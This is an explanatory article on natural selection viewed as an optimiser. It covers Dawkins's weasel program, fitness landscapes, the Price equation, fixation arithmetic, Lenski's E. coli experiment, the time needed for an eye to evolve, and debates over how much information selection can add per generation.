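# Natural selection as an optimiser, and evolutionary search in computers

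## How variation and selection produce design

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length in *On the Origin of Species* a year later. It explains how eyes and wings, whose parts fit together so well that they seem to need a designer, could have come about without one. Engineers have since copied the process in evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the better ones.

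The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs. Cubs take after their parents, so the next generation contains more long-legged wolves, and the cycle repeats. The case is imagined, but most of the subject's vocabulary applies to it.

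A wolf's genotype is its inherited description, the DNA. Its phenotype is the body and behaviour that this description produces, including the length of its legs. A mutation is a change that occurs when a cell copies the genotype, and mutations are the source of new variants of a gene (alleles). Recombination, or crossover, makes a new genotype from parts of two parents, so a cub can combine its mother's long legs with its father's thick fur. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes a textbook definition of fitness as the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the average member of the population. By this definition, a type of wolf that is strong and long-lived but sterile has a fitness of zero.

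Chance also affects which variants spread. A rockfall may kill the only long-legged wolf before it breeds. Biologists call chance changes in a variant's frequency in a finite population genetic drift. A variant reaches fixation when the whole population carries it, and how long that takes depends on the size of its advantage and of the population.

### The conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin's first version, from 1970, required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith shows that this requirement is too strong. For example, when tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation and height runs in families, average height increases,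 even if height does not affect fitness in the next generation.

The later version also has problems. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that leg length in wolves may stay the same even if long-legged wolves have more cubs on average and cubs resemble their parents on average, because the long-legged wolves with many cubs may be the ones whose cubs don't resemble them. Godfrey-Smith adds a case in which every individual of two types splits into two offspring, but type A does so daily and type B every second day. Type A multiplies by 2 a day and type B only by √2, so A takes over even though every individual has the same number of offspring. Counting offspring works as a definition of fitness when generations are synchronised; otherwise fitness depends on the rate of increase.

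These repairs leave the core intact, and it is very general. It does not require DNA. Godfrey-Smith argues that variation need not be random either, because selection can work on changes that already tend in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. Copying does not have to be exact, since some resemblance between parent and offspring is enough.

### Cumulative selection and the weasel program

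An eye is harder to explain than a wolf's longer legs, but evolution can build one over many steps. A long-standing objection holds that complex organs are too improbable to have arisen by chance, but it wrongly assumes that evolution must find the right design in a single draw. The objection's arithmetic is correct. A single chain of the blood protein haemoglobin has 146 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, which allows about 10^190 different chains.

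In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins described a small program that shows the difference this makes. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 27 symbols, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A computer typing a billion random strings a second would need roughly 4 × 10^23 years to type that many.

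Dawkins's program also begins with a random string. But it makes copies of that string with occasional random errors, compares the copies with the target, and keeps only the closest one, which becomes the parent of the next generation. In the three runs Dawkins reported, it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

In a simplified version, each copy differs from its parent at one randomly chosen position, which receives a random symbol, and the program keeps the copy only if it is closer to the target. When *m* characters are still wrong, the chance that a copy is an improvement is *m*/28 × 1/27, so the average wait is 756/*m* copies. Adding up the waits from 28 wrong characters down to one gives about 3,000 copies. The changes are random, as in random typing, but the program keeps a partly correct string and builds on it, so the waits for the 28 characters add up instead of multiplying.

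A target sentence guides selection in the program, but natural selection has no such distant goal. Dawkins recognised this, as even a critical essay, *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, acknowledges. He then wrote a second program without a target, although a person still does the selecting. Nine numbers serve as the genotype and a branching line drawing as the phenotype, and the person picks one drawing from each generation of mutants. In 29 generations, Dawkins bred a single dot into something like an insect.

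In the weasel program, every correct letter raises the score, whatever the other letters are. This matters more than the fixed target. If the program gave credit only for the complete sentence, it would have no partial success to keep and would again have to search among 10^40 strings. The program therefore shows that cumulative selection is enormously faster than chance *if* a path of small improvements exists, but it is no evidence that such a path leads to any particular organ. Darwin argued that one leads to the eye, because a patch of light-sensitive tissue is already useful and so is each further gain in sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the fair caution that showing how something could be explained is different from explaining it.

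### In what sense selection is an optimiser

Biologists picture the paths evolution can take as routes across a fitness landscape. Each genotype is a point on a map, similar genotypes lie close together, and the height of a point is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. A local optimum is the top of a hill, a genotype fitter than all its near neighbours, though there may be a much higher hill elsewhere.

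How far a population climbs depends on how its genes interact. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) compares two extremes of a standard model in which a population starts from a random genotype. In one, each site in the genome contributes to fitness independently, as the letters do in the weasel program. The fitness landscape then has a single peak, which the population always reaches after changing about 75% of its sites. In the other, a change at any site alters the effect of changes at every other site. This landscape is so rugged that the population gets stuck after about ln(3*L* − 1) beneficial mutations, where *L* is the number of sites, or about 17 mutations for a bacterium with 5,000,000 sites. Peck and Waxman note that gene interactions are ubiquitous in real organisms, but the existence of eyes suggests that real landscapes are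 much less rugged than the second extreme.

Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, two founders of mathematical genetics, disagreed for more than thirty years about whether populations often escape from local optima. Wright thought that drift could carry a small, partly isolated group down through a valley to the foot of a higher hill. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, Frank (2011) interprets Fisher as accepting that fluctuations in gene combinations matter, but denying that small groups were necessary, because fluctuating selection disturbs large populations as well.

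On either view, selection is an optimiser only in a limited sense. It searches locally, tending to replace genotypes with similar ones that leave more offspring, and it can stop far from the best design available.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

In the 1970s George Price published an equation for how far selection moves a population in one generation. Let *z* be any measurable trait and *w* the relative fitness of its bearers, scaled so that the average is 1. If offspring have the same trait values as their parents, then, as *The Price equation program* (2018) sets it out, the change in the average of *z* is

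$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly fitness and the trait go up and down together. To use made-up numbers, let half the wolves have legs of 72 cm and a fitness of 1.1, and the other half legs of 68 cm and a fitness of 0.9. The covariance is 0.2, so average leg length should go from 70 cm to 70.2 cm. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the long-legged type now makes up 55% of the population. If all wolves left equally many cubs, or all had equally long legs, the covariance would be zero and selection would do nothing.

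The full equation adds a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. If the cubs of 72 cm wolves averaged only 71 cm and those of 68 cm wolves averaged 69 cm, this term would be −0.1 cm and would cancel half the gain.

Some theorists think the Price equation achieves very little. Nowak and Highfield call it equivalent to a tautology and say it leaves people believing they have built a model when they haven't. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a mathematical tautology but argues that it is useful for separating change due to selection from all other change. He seems right about that, but the critics are right that the equation predicts nothing on its own. It covers a single step, so following a population over many generations requires further assumptions about fitness and inheritance in later generations.

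Fisher's fundamental theorem, from 1930, applies similar reasoning to fitness itself. If both types of wolf above breed true and their fitness values stay the same, average fitness rises from 1 to 1.01. That gain of 0.01 equals the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely the two types differ. Real organisms don't always breed true, so Fisher counted only the additive genetic variance, the part predicted by adding up the average effects of single alleles. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) gives a modern paraphrase of the theorem, in which this variance equals the *partial* increase in mean fitness that comes from selection changing allele frequencies.

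For about forty years nearly everyone overlooked the word "partial". Commentators took Fisher to mean that the average fitness of a population never falls, and then found many exceptions. Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 showed what he had meant. Frank explains in his essay on the two rivals that Fisher measured the gain in fitness with the environment held fixed at a single instant. The environment in this sense includes competitors, other species and even the rest of the gene pool, and selection changes several of these. Fisher called the change in fitness caused by a changing environment the deterioration of the environment, and he expected it to cancel most of the gain because no population can grow for ever.

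### When selection does not raise fitness or help the species

The benefit of a trait can cancel out once the whole population has it. Suppose that the supply of prey is fixed, and that a long-legged wolf catches 10% more prey than a short-legged one but loses 2% of its food to the upkeep of its legs. Long legs spread until every wolf has them. Each wolf then gets only its old share of the prey but still loses the 2%. The population ends up slightly worse off, even though long-legged wolves did better than their short-legged rivals at every stage of the spread.

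This is a case of frequency dependence, in which the fitness of a type depends on how common it is. If each type instead does better when it is rare, the two types settle at a stable mixture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Selection continues to act, but the proportions no longer change.

Sexual reproduction can also keep a population's average fitness below that of its best genotype. Suppose a gene has two alleles, and individuals with one of each have a fitness of 1, while those with two identical alleles have a fitness of 0.8. Selection holds the alleles at equal frequency, but sexual reproduction separates each pair in every generation, so half the offspring have two identical alleles and the average fitness stays at 0.9.

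An allele can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Normally each of a parent's two alleles gets into half of its sperm or eggs, but some alleles get into more than half, an effect called meiotic drive. If an allele gets into 90% of them but reduces its carrier's offspring by a fifth, the number of offspring that inherit it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of a normal-sized litter, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary allele, so it spreads while it is rare. Such cases led Dawkins and others to treat genes, rather than organisms or species, as what selection acts on.

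Finally, the fitness landscape itself may change. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) shows formally that when the fitness function changes over time, the total change in a population's fitness is the effect of adaptation plus the effect of the changing function, and this sum can be negative. When the forest spreads over open ground, the long legs that selection favoured there may become a hindrance, and any further adaptation starts from the traits the population already has.

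In all of these cases, selection depends only on how many offspring each type leaves under current conditions, one generation at a time. It does not favour a mutation for being half of a superb organ if the other half is missing. Nor does it act against an allele that will eventually drive the species extinct until that allele reduces the number of offspring its bearers leave. How a phenotype achieves its reproductive success also makes no difference. A wolf that hunts well and a wolf that steals from other wolves are equally fit if they raise the same number of cubs.

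## How fast natural selection works

Selection acts one generation at a time, so its speed depends on how many generations a beneficial mutation takes to spread. In the 1920s, population geneticists worked out the basic arithmetic of how such a mutation spreads from one individual to the whole population.

### The chance that a new mutation spreads

The selection coefficient, *s*, measures a mutation's relative advantage. If *s* = 0.03, carriers have 3% more offspring on average than the rest of the population. This does little to protect a new mutation. In a population of constant size, its first carrier passes on 1.03 copies on average, but may by chance pass on none, in which case the mutation is lost.

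In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how often a mutation escapes this early loss. Let *p* be the chance that the line descending from a single copy never dies out. If the number of copies that each carrier passes on follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent, rare events) with an average of 1 + *s*, then

$$1 - p = e^{-(1+s)p}$$

For small *s*, expanding the right-hand side gives *sp* ≈ *p*²/2, so *p* ≈ 2*s*. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading; otherwise, drift eliminates it. In a population of 100,000 with one copy of the gene per individual, a mutation with no effect has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of spreading.

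Haldane's formula leaves out population size because the mutation is mainly at risk of being lost while it is rare. Once there are 100 copies, the chance of losing all of them is about 0.94^100, or 0.2%, and it is nearly the same in a population of a hundred thousand as in one of a billion.

The formula applies when the population is large and constant in size and *s* is small. It also assumes that the variance in offspring number is about 1, as in the Poisson case. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general version, which is 2*s* divided by this variance. If a few individuals produce most of the young and the variance is 4, the 6% chance falls to 1.5%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports a simulation that introduced one mutant into a population of 250,000 and repeated this 200,000 times for each value of *s*. The results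 followed 2*s* closely when *s* was small and dropped below it as *s* grew. This drop is expected, because at *s* = 0.5 the formula gives 100%, while the equation above gives 58%.

### The time to fixation

For a mutation that survives, growth becomes fairly predictable. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + *s*. The ratio is about 1 to *N* at the start, where *N* is the size of the population, and about *N* to 1 at the end, so it has to grow by a factor of *N*². This takes approximately

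$$\frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the limits of natural selection by a writer on AI, works through some cases. A 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A 1% advantage in a population of 1,000,000 takes about 2,763.

In the 768-generation case, the mutation takes about 230 generations to reach 1% of the population, about 306 to go from 1% to 99%, and another 230 to replace the last non-carriers. Population size has a modest effect because the time depends on its logarithm. Making the population ten times as large adds 153 generations, whereas halving the mutation's advantage doubles the total time.

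The formula slightly overestimates how long a mutation takes to spread, because mutations that survive the early risk of chance loss have usually multiplied faster than average while rare. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* derives a fuller expression, roughly 2(ln 2*Ns* + 0.58)/*s*, which gives 618 and 2,096 generations for the same two cases. Both versions assume that *s* stays constant as the mutation spreads, which is often false, as the frequency-dependent examples above show.

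### The wait for the mutation

The mutation first has to occur. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million bases per generation. In a population of a million, a particular change to a single base then appears about once every 100 generations. Each occurrence has a 6% chance of succeeding, so it takes about 17 occurrences on average, or some 1,700 generations, for one to succeed.

| Population | Advantage | Chance of fixation | Average wait for a successful copy (generations) | Time to spread (generations) |
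|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 6% | 16,700 | 768 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 6% | 1,700 | 921 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 5,000 | 2,763 |

In each of these cases the wait for a useful mutation is longer than the time it takes to spread, and in the small population it is more than twenty times longer. The wait can be shorter if many different mutations produce much the same benefit, because the population then does not need one particular base to change. It can also be shorter if the useful variant is already present at low frequency when the environment changes.

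### Adaptations with several parts

Suppose that allele A is useful by itself and that allele B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry A. While only 1% of the population has A, a new copy of B has an average advantage of 0.05%, so by Haldane's formula its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once A is fixed, the chance is 10%. So B will probably spread only after A has become common, and a further improvement that depends on both will probably spread only after B has too.

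This averaging assumes that sexual reproduction keeps separating B from A. In an asexual population, a copy of B that arises in a carrier of A stays with A and has the full 5% advantage from the start. But only 1% of new copies arise in carriers of A, so the overall chance is again about 0.1%.

Yudkowsky estimates that a complex adaptation takes several million years to evolve, with each step taking around a thousand generations. Selection can't design two parts together, or change part A in anticipation of part B, as an engineer can. If A were useless without B, it would have to spread by drift, and a new mutation has a one in a million chance of doing that in a population with a million copies of the gene.

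### Competition between beneficial mutations

So far this section has considered one beneficial mutation at a time. Large populations produce many at once, and in asexual organisms these compete. Suppose one bacterium in a flask acquires a mutation that gives it a 3% advantage, and another acquires a different mutation that gives it a 2% advantage. Either mutation would spread if it were alone. Together, both increase at first, but once the 3% type is common, the 2% type reproduces more slowly than most of its competitors and dies out. Its mutation is lost until it arises again in a cell that already has the other. Biologists call this clonal interference.

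A hypothetical example shows how severe it can be. An asexual population of a million has 1,000 sites where a mutation would bring a 3% advantage. At the error rate above, ten such mutations appear in every generation, and 0.6 of them would spread if they had no rivals. One of them takes 921 generations to spread, and in that time about 550 others appear that would also have spread without rivals. Most of them are in separate lineages, and all but one of those lineages will disappear.

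Recombination relieves the problem. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* models two beneficial mutations that start on different chromosomes. Recombination puts both on one chromosome while the single mutants are spreading, and the resulting double mutant then outcompetes them. A sexual population can therefore combine improvements that arose in different individuals, whereas an asexual one would have to acquire them one after another in a single line of descent.

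### Lenski's experiment with bacteria

The longest direct test of these ideas began in February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells. The bacteria reproduce asexually in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where it multiplies a hundredfold (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). This takes about 6.6 doublings, so 500 generations pass in 75 days. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria remain alive and can later compete against their descendants.

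To measure fitness, researchers mix two strains that form colonies of different colours, let them grow together and count the colonies before and after. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. It rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. By an earlier fit to the first 50,000 generations, average fitness relative to the ancestor after *t* generations was

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

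This gives a gain of about 46% by generation 10,000 and only 72% by generation 60,000. The formula is a power law, under which progress slows without reaching a limit. A rival curve levelled off at a gain of 70%. Lenski and colleagues tested both on new data from more than 1,100 competitions among samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness increased by 5.1%, whereas the power law had predicted 3.9% and the rival curve 1.3%. The bacteria had evidently not run out of improvements, even after decades in a constant environment, though no finite experiment can show that they never will.

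Fitness here means success in competition. When grown in separate flasks, the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor did, although the cells are larger. *The stagnation paradox* corrects the common belief that the evolved bacteria must also do better alone.

The slowdown has at least two causes. Beneficial mutations bring smaller gains to bacteria that are already fit, and competing lineages interfere with one another. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions*, tracked 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of one population and found this interference. Branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods, although Lenski's group had expected each beneficial mutation to drive its competitors extinct, according to MSU Today's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*.

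The simple formulas also wrongly treat *s* as a constant. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports measurements showing that the benefit of five mutations from the early generations of the experiment depended on how common the mutations were. Biologists had considered these mutations beneficial in all circumstances.

The experiment is still running. It moved to Texas in 2022 and reached 80,000 generations in August 2024. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that it resumed at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at generation 82,000, and that the laboratory froze samples at generation 82,500 that November.

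Alexa Morton, the manager of Barrick's laboratory in Texas, happened to observe a mutation while it was spreading. One population had always formed white colonies. At generation 80,000 there was one red colony among a hundred or so white ones, at 80,500 the colours were about equal, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. A rise from 1% to 50% in 500 generations implies an advantage of roughly 1% by the arithmetic above, though a single colony is a poor measure of the starting frequency. The colour mutation has no effect on fitness in these flasks. It probably spread because it was in the same genome as a beneficial mutation, which Morton had not yet identified.

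### The late arrival of citrate use

The flasks have always contained citrate, a possible food that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that at around 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use it. No other population had done so after 30 years.

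Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced how the bacteria came to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. They already had a gene for a protein that takes up citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 base pairs, placing a copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. The new ability was weak at first. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a related strain, it took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, whereas the bacteria in the experiment are transferred every 24 hours. Even so, the strain had an advantage of about 1%. Later mutations made further copies of the new arrangement, and after 33,000 generations the citrate users dominated a population that had become several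 times larger.

The duplication alone doesn't explain the delay. Researchers had restarted evolution from 270 frozen samples, and 13 of them, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced citrate users. From the family tree of those samples, Blount and colleagues inferred that at least two earlier mutations had prepared the bacteria to use citrate. They also put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor, which then grew poorly on citrate, whereas a prepared strain grew well.

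*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes part of this preparation to an earlier adaptation to acetate, a waste product of other cells. Before that adaptation, access to citrate had been harmful. Weaker competition also helped. By generation 31,000, mutations with large benefits had become rare, so a variant with a 1% advantage could persist, whereas stronger rivals would have displaced it earlier. The two obstacles described above, interdependent parts and clonal interference, together delayed a very beneficial change for about fifteen years.

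### An estimate for the eye

Nobody can watch an eye evolve in an experiment, so the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled the process mathematically in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They changed its dimensions and protein density in steps of 1%, each of which had to improve the calculated image. After 1,829 steps the patch had become a camera-type eye with a lens. Because steps of 1% compound, the total change is equivalent to making a single length 80 million times longer.

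To convert steps into generations, they assumed that each trait has a standard deviation of about 1% of its average, that half of this variation is heritable, and that the animals that breed exceed the average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The average then changes by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005%, per generation. At that rate the transformation takes about 364,000 generations, or less than half a million years for small aquatic animals that breed once a year.

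*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, though people often call it a computer simulation. No population of simulated animals evolved an eye. The model also assumes that heritable variation in the right direction is always available, so it leaves out the wait for mutations. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the assumptions. Its preliminary results support the estimate, with the reservation that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and omits the nerve circuits that vision requires. In *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, an undergraduate thesis that used a genetic algorithm, Rhodes (2007) argues that the calculation neglects locally optimal paths and so underestimates the time by a factor of 5 or more.

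These objections are reasonable, but they don't change the conclusion much. Five times the original figure is 1.8 million generations. Under a much harsher assumption, each of the 1,829 steps needs its own new mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million, and can start only after the previous step has finished. Each step then takes 5,000 generations of waiting and 2,763 of spreading, for a total of about 14 million generations. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years. If a path of small improvements exists, there was plenty of time to follow it, even if the nerve circuits took several times longer than the eye.

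### Generations and years

Even when natural selection needs many generations, it can be quick if each generation is short. The 768 generations in the first example would take humans about 19,000 years, at 25 years each, but Lenski's bacteria go through that many in 116 days. Some microbes go through tens of generations a day, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*.

Microbes also evolve quickly because there are so many of them. Among a billion cells, a mutation that occurs once in 100 million copyings appears about ten times per generation, so there is hardly any wait for it. A mutation can give an enormous advantage. If an antibiotic kills all of a billion cells except one resistant mutant, the mutant has taken over at once, and its descendants can restore the population in 30 doublings, which take ten hours at 20 minutes each. For similar reasons, viruses can evolve drug resistance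 within a single patient in days or weeks.

Large animals adapt slowly when they depend on new mutations. In a population of 100,000 with a generation time of 25 years, the average wait for one particular mutation to arise and avoid being lost by chance while still rare would be over 400,000 years, even if it gave a 3% advantage. When large animals do adapt quickly, they mostly rely on variants that the population already carries.

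## How much information selection can add in each generation

Fixation times measure how long one mutation takes to spread, but selection can act on many sites in a genome at once. Several theorists have therefore asked how much information selection can add to a genome each generation, and their answers differ by a factor of thousands.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A site in DNA can hold any of four nucleotides, so choosing one takes two bits. If selection fixes particular nucleotides at *n* sites, it adds 2*n* bits. The other sites stay random, and a second population evolving under identical conditions would probably end up with different nucleotides there. The human genome has about 3 billion sites, so it could hold at most 6 billion bits. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton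 and Tkačik (2022) think it likely contains far less.

Suppose a population doubles when it breeds, and half of the offspring then die. At one site, each of the four nucleotides starts at a frequency of 25%, and only one is useful. If only animals without the useful nucleotide die, its frequency rises to 50% in the first generation and 100% in the second, so selection has added two bits in two generations. If the deaths are unrelated to the site, selection adds no information there.

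Killing half the offspring seems equivalent to one yes-or-no choice per generation, which would add at most one bit of information. Researchers dispute whether this limit still applies when selection acts on thousands of sites in the genome at once.

### The limits of Kimura and Worden

The geneticist Motoo Kimura gave the first detailed answer in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured information by how improbable a genotype would be by chance. He tied the growth of this information to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses because some members still carry the worse allele while a better one replaces it.

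A short calculation for a population with one copy of each gene shows the connection. Let the better allele have frequency *p* and advantage *s*. The average individual falls short of the best type by *s*(1 − *p*), and *p* grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation. Adding up the shortfall until the allele is fixed gives a total load of ln(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting frequency. The size of *s* drops out, because a stronger advantage costs more per generation but for fewer generations. The replacement adds log₂(1/*p*₀) bits, so if *L* is the load per generation, the gain per generation is

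$$H = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,L$$

When a population can at most double each generation, the load cannot exceed ln 2 and the gain cannot exceed one bit. Later writers usually attribute this maximum to Kimura, but his estimate for actual evolution was lower. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), he used the hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and dominance to keep the total load small, and put the load at 0.199. That gives 0.29 bits per generation, and he estimated that about 10⁸ bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

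The load argument goes back to Haldane, who assumed that a change in the environment makes existing variants useful. *Substitution load revisited* points out that the maximum speed in Haldane's scheme depends mainly on how common those variants are at the start. A new mutation begins as a single copy, so replacing the old allele with it requires more selective deaths.

Robert Worden proposed a similar limit in 1995 and extended it to sexual populations. His *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) restates it as a long-run maximum information gain of about log₂(*b*/2) bits per generation, where *b* is the average number of offspring per pair. Two of the *b* offspring survive in a stable population, so four offspring per pair allow one bit and sixteen allow three. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* adopted a figure of one bit for mammals.

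Worden's limit applies to information that shows in the phenotype. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than one in which half have blue eyes and half brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. Because all traits share the limit, Worden allows the brain only a fraction of a bit per generation. Human brains have been enlarging rapidly for only about 2 million years, so he infers that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. He concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

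### MacKay's model

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for sexual populations. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles in each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed.

In a random starting population, the average genome has *G*/2 good sites, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only that half adds about 0.4√*G* good sites to the average. With 10,000 sites, the average rises from 5,000 to 5,040. Mating then shuffles the parents' genomes, so the offspring differ from one another again and the next round of selection brings a similar gain.

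If *p* is the fraction of good sites, the standard deviation is √(*Gp*(1 − *p*)), and the increase in *p* per generation is

$$\Delta p \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}$$

Summing these steps from *p* = 1/2 to *p* = 1 gives about 2√*G* generations. Each site gains one bit by going from an even mixture to the good variant, so the population gains *G* bits, an average of about ½√*G* per generation. With 10,000 sites, it gains 10,000 bits in 200 generations, or 50 per generation. The real process is somewhat slower, because one round of mating restores only part of the variation that selection removes. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the rate is thousands of bits per generation.

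MacKay found that a population without recombination can gain at most about one bit per generation. If each individual had two offspring and none died, *N* asexual founders would have *N* × 2^*t* descendants after *t* generations, each with its own random mutations. Selection can only choose among these descendants, so it can't reliably find a genome whose probability of arising by chance is much less than one in *N* × 2^*t*. This limits the gain to about *t* + log₂*N* bits in *t* generations, or one bit per generation in the long run. The limit doesn't apply with recombination, because a surviving offspring combines the results of selection in many separate lines of descent.

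### Whether fitness adds up

Worden responded in 2022 that MacKay's model is irrelevant to any living species. His main objection is to additive fitness, the assumption that every good site adds its share to fitness regardless of the other sites. A protein's ability to catalyse a reaction depends on how the whole chain folds, so nobody could assemble a working protein by correcting its letters independently. In a chain of chemical reactions, one missing enzyme can make all the others useless. Worden argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, so it is zero if any one term is zero.

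The objection is right about proteins built from nothing, but MacKay's result does not fail just because fitness is a product of terms. In his model the fitter half survives, so only the ranking of individuals matters. If each good site multiplies fitness by 1.01 instead of adding a fixed amount, the individual with the most good sites still ranks first, and the same individuals survive. The result fails when a change that is good in one genome is bad in another, or has no effect until other changes are in place. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome. He also tried a version in which sites contributed through products of pairs, and the fast increase remained.

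Worden supports his case with the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. A combination that specifies four bits starts in one individual in 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so the rate is about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can't think of any way sex could speed this up.

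But the rate is slow because each stage starts only after the last one finishes. If 1,000 changes of this kind are useful independently of one another, a sexual population can spread them all at once. After 270 generations, each would have reached a frequency of about 93%, and the population would have gained more than 3,000 bits, or about 12 per generation. Even at the peak, only about 1% of individuals would have an expected number of offspring more than twice the average. Four offspring per pair would be nearly enough, and Worden's limit for that number is one bit per generation.

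Such changes seem to exist in large numbers for many traits, since genetic surveys commonly find many sites that each have a small effect. Worden's point about supply is better, because MacKay starts with a good variant at half of all sites, whereas real good variants are rare and must first arise by mutation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a summary of an online discussion, gives a version of MacKay's argument that includes this. With random mating and perfect selection, the gain grows as the square root of the number of beneficial mutations entering the population.

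### A general bound

Worden also complained that MacKay had never properly defined the information he was counting. Hledík and colleagues supply a definition by comparing evolution under selection with evolution without it. If an outcome *u* has probability *ψ*(*u*) with selection and *φ*(*u*) without, the information is

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2 \frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

If selection raises the probability of one nucleotide at a site from 25% to 100%, it adds two bits of information. If it raises the probability only to 40%, leaving the other three nucleotides at 20% each, it adds 0.08 bits. The definition therefore also covers sites that selection influences without fixing.

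The outcome can be the state of the whole population (the frequencies of all its genotypes), the genotype of one randomly chosen individual, or that individual's phenotype. Hledík and colleagues write the corresponding amounts as *D*(*X*), *D*(*G*) and *D*(*Z*), and show that

$$D(X) \ge D(G) \ge D(Z)$$

Any information in the phenotype must be encoded in the genotype, but the genotype can also contain information that doesn't show in the phenotype, because different genotypes can produce similar phenotypes. The population can contain more information than the genotype, because selection may change how varied a population is without changing the average frequency of any genotype. A limit on *D*(*X*), the information in the population, therefore also limits the information in the genotype and the phenotype.

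Worden also objected that MacKay's model has only about *G* levels of fitness, so knowing an individual's level conveys at most log₂*G* bits, about 13 for 10,000 sites. But by the definition of *D*(*Z*), a population that has reached the top level holds 10,000 bits of information in its phenotype, because a random genome has only a one in 2^10,000 chance of being good at every site.

Hledík and colleagues then prove that in each generation

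$$\Delta D(X) \le kN\langle C\rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures variation in fitness, and the brackets mean that the bound uses the expected value of *C*. The frequency of genotype *g* is *x_g*, and its fitness relative to the average is *w_g*. If half the offspring die for genetic reasons, the survivors have a relative fitness of 2 and the rest have 0, so *C* is one bit. If all the offspring are equally fit, *C* is zero.

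The older limits allow a gain of at most about *C*. The new bound is about *N* times as high, so for a population of 10,000, MacKay's figure of 50 bits per generation is well below it.
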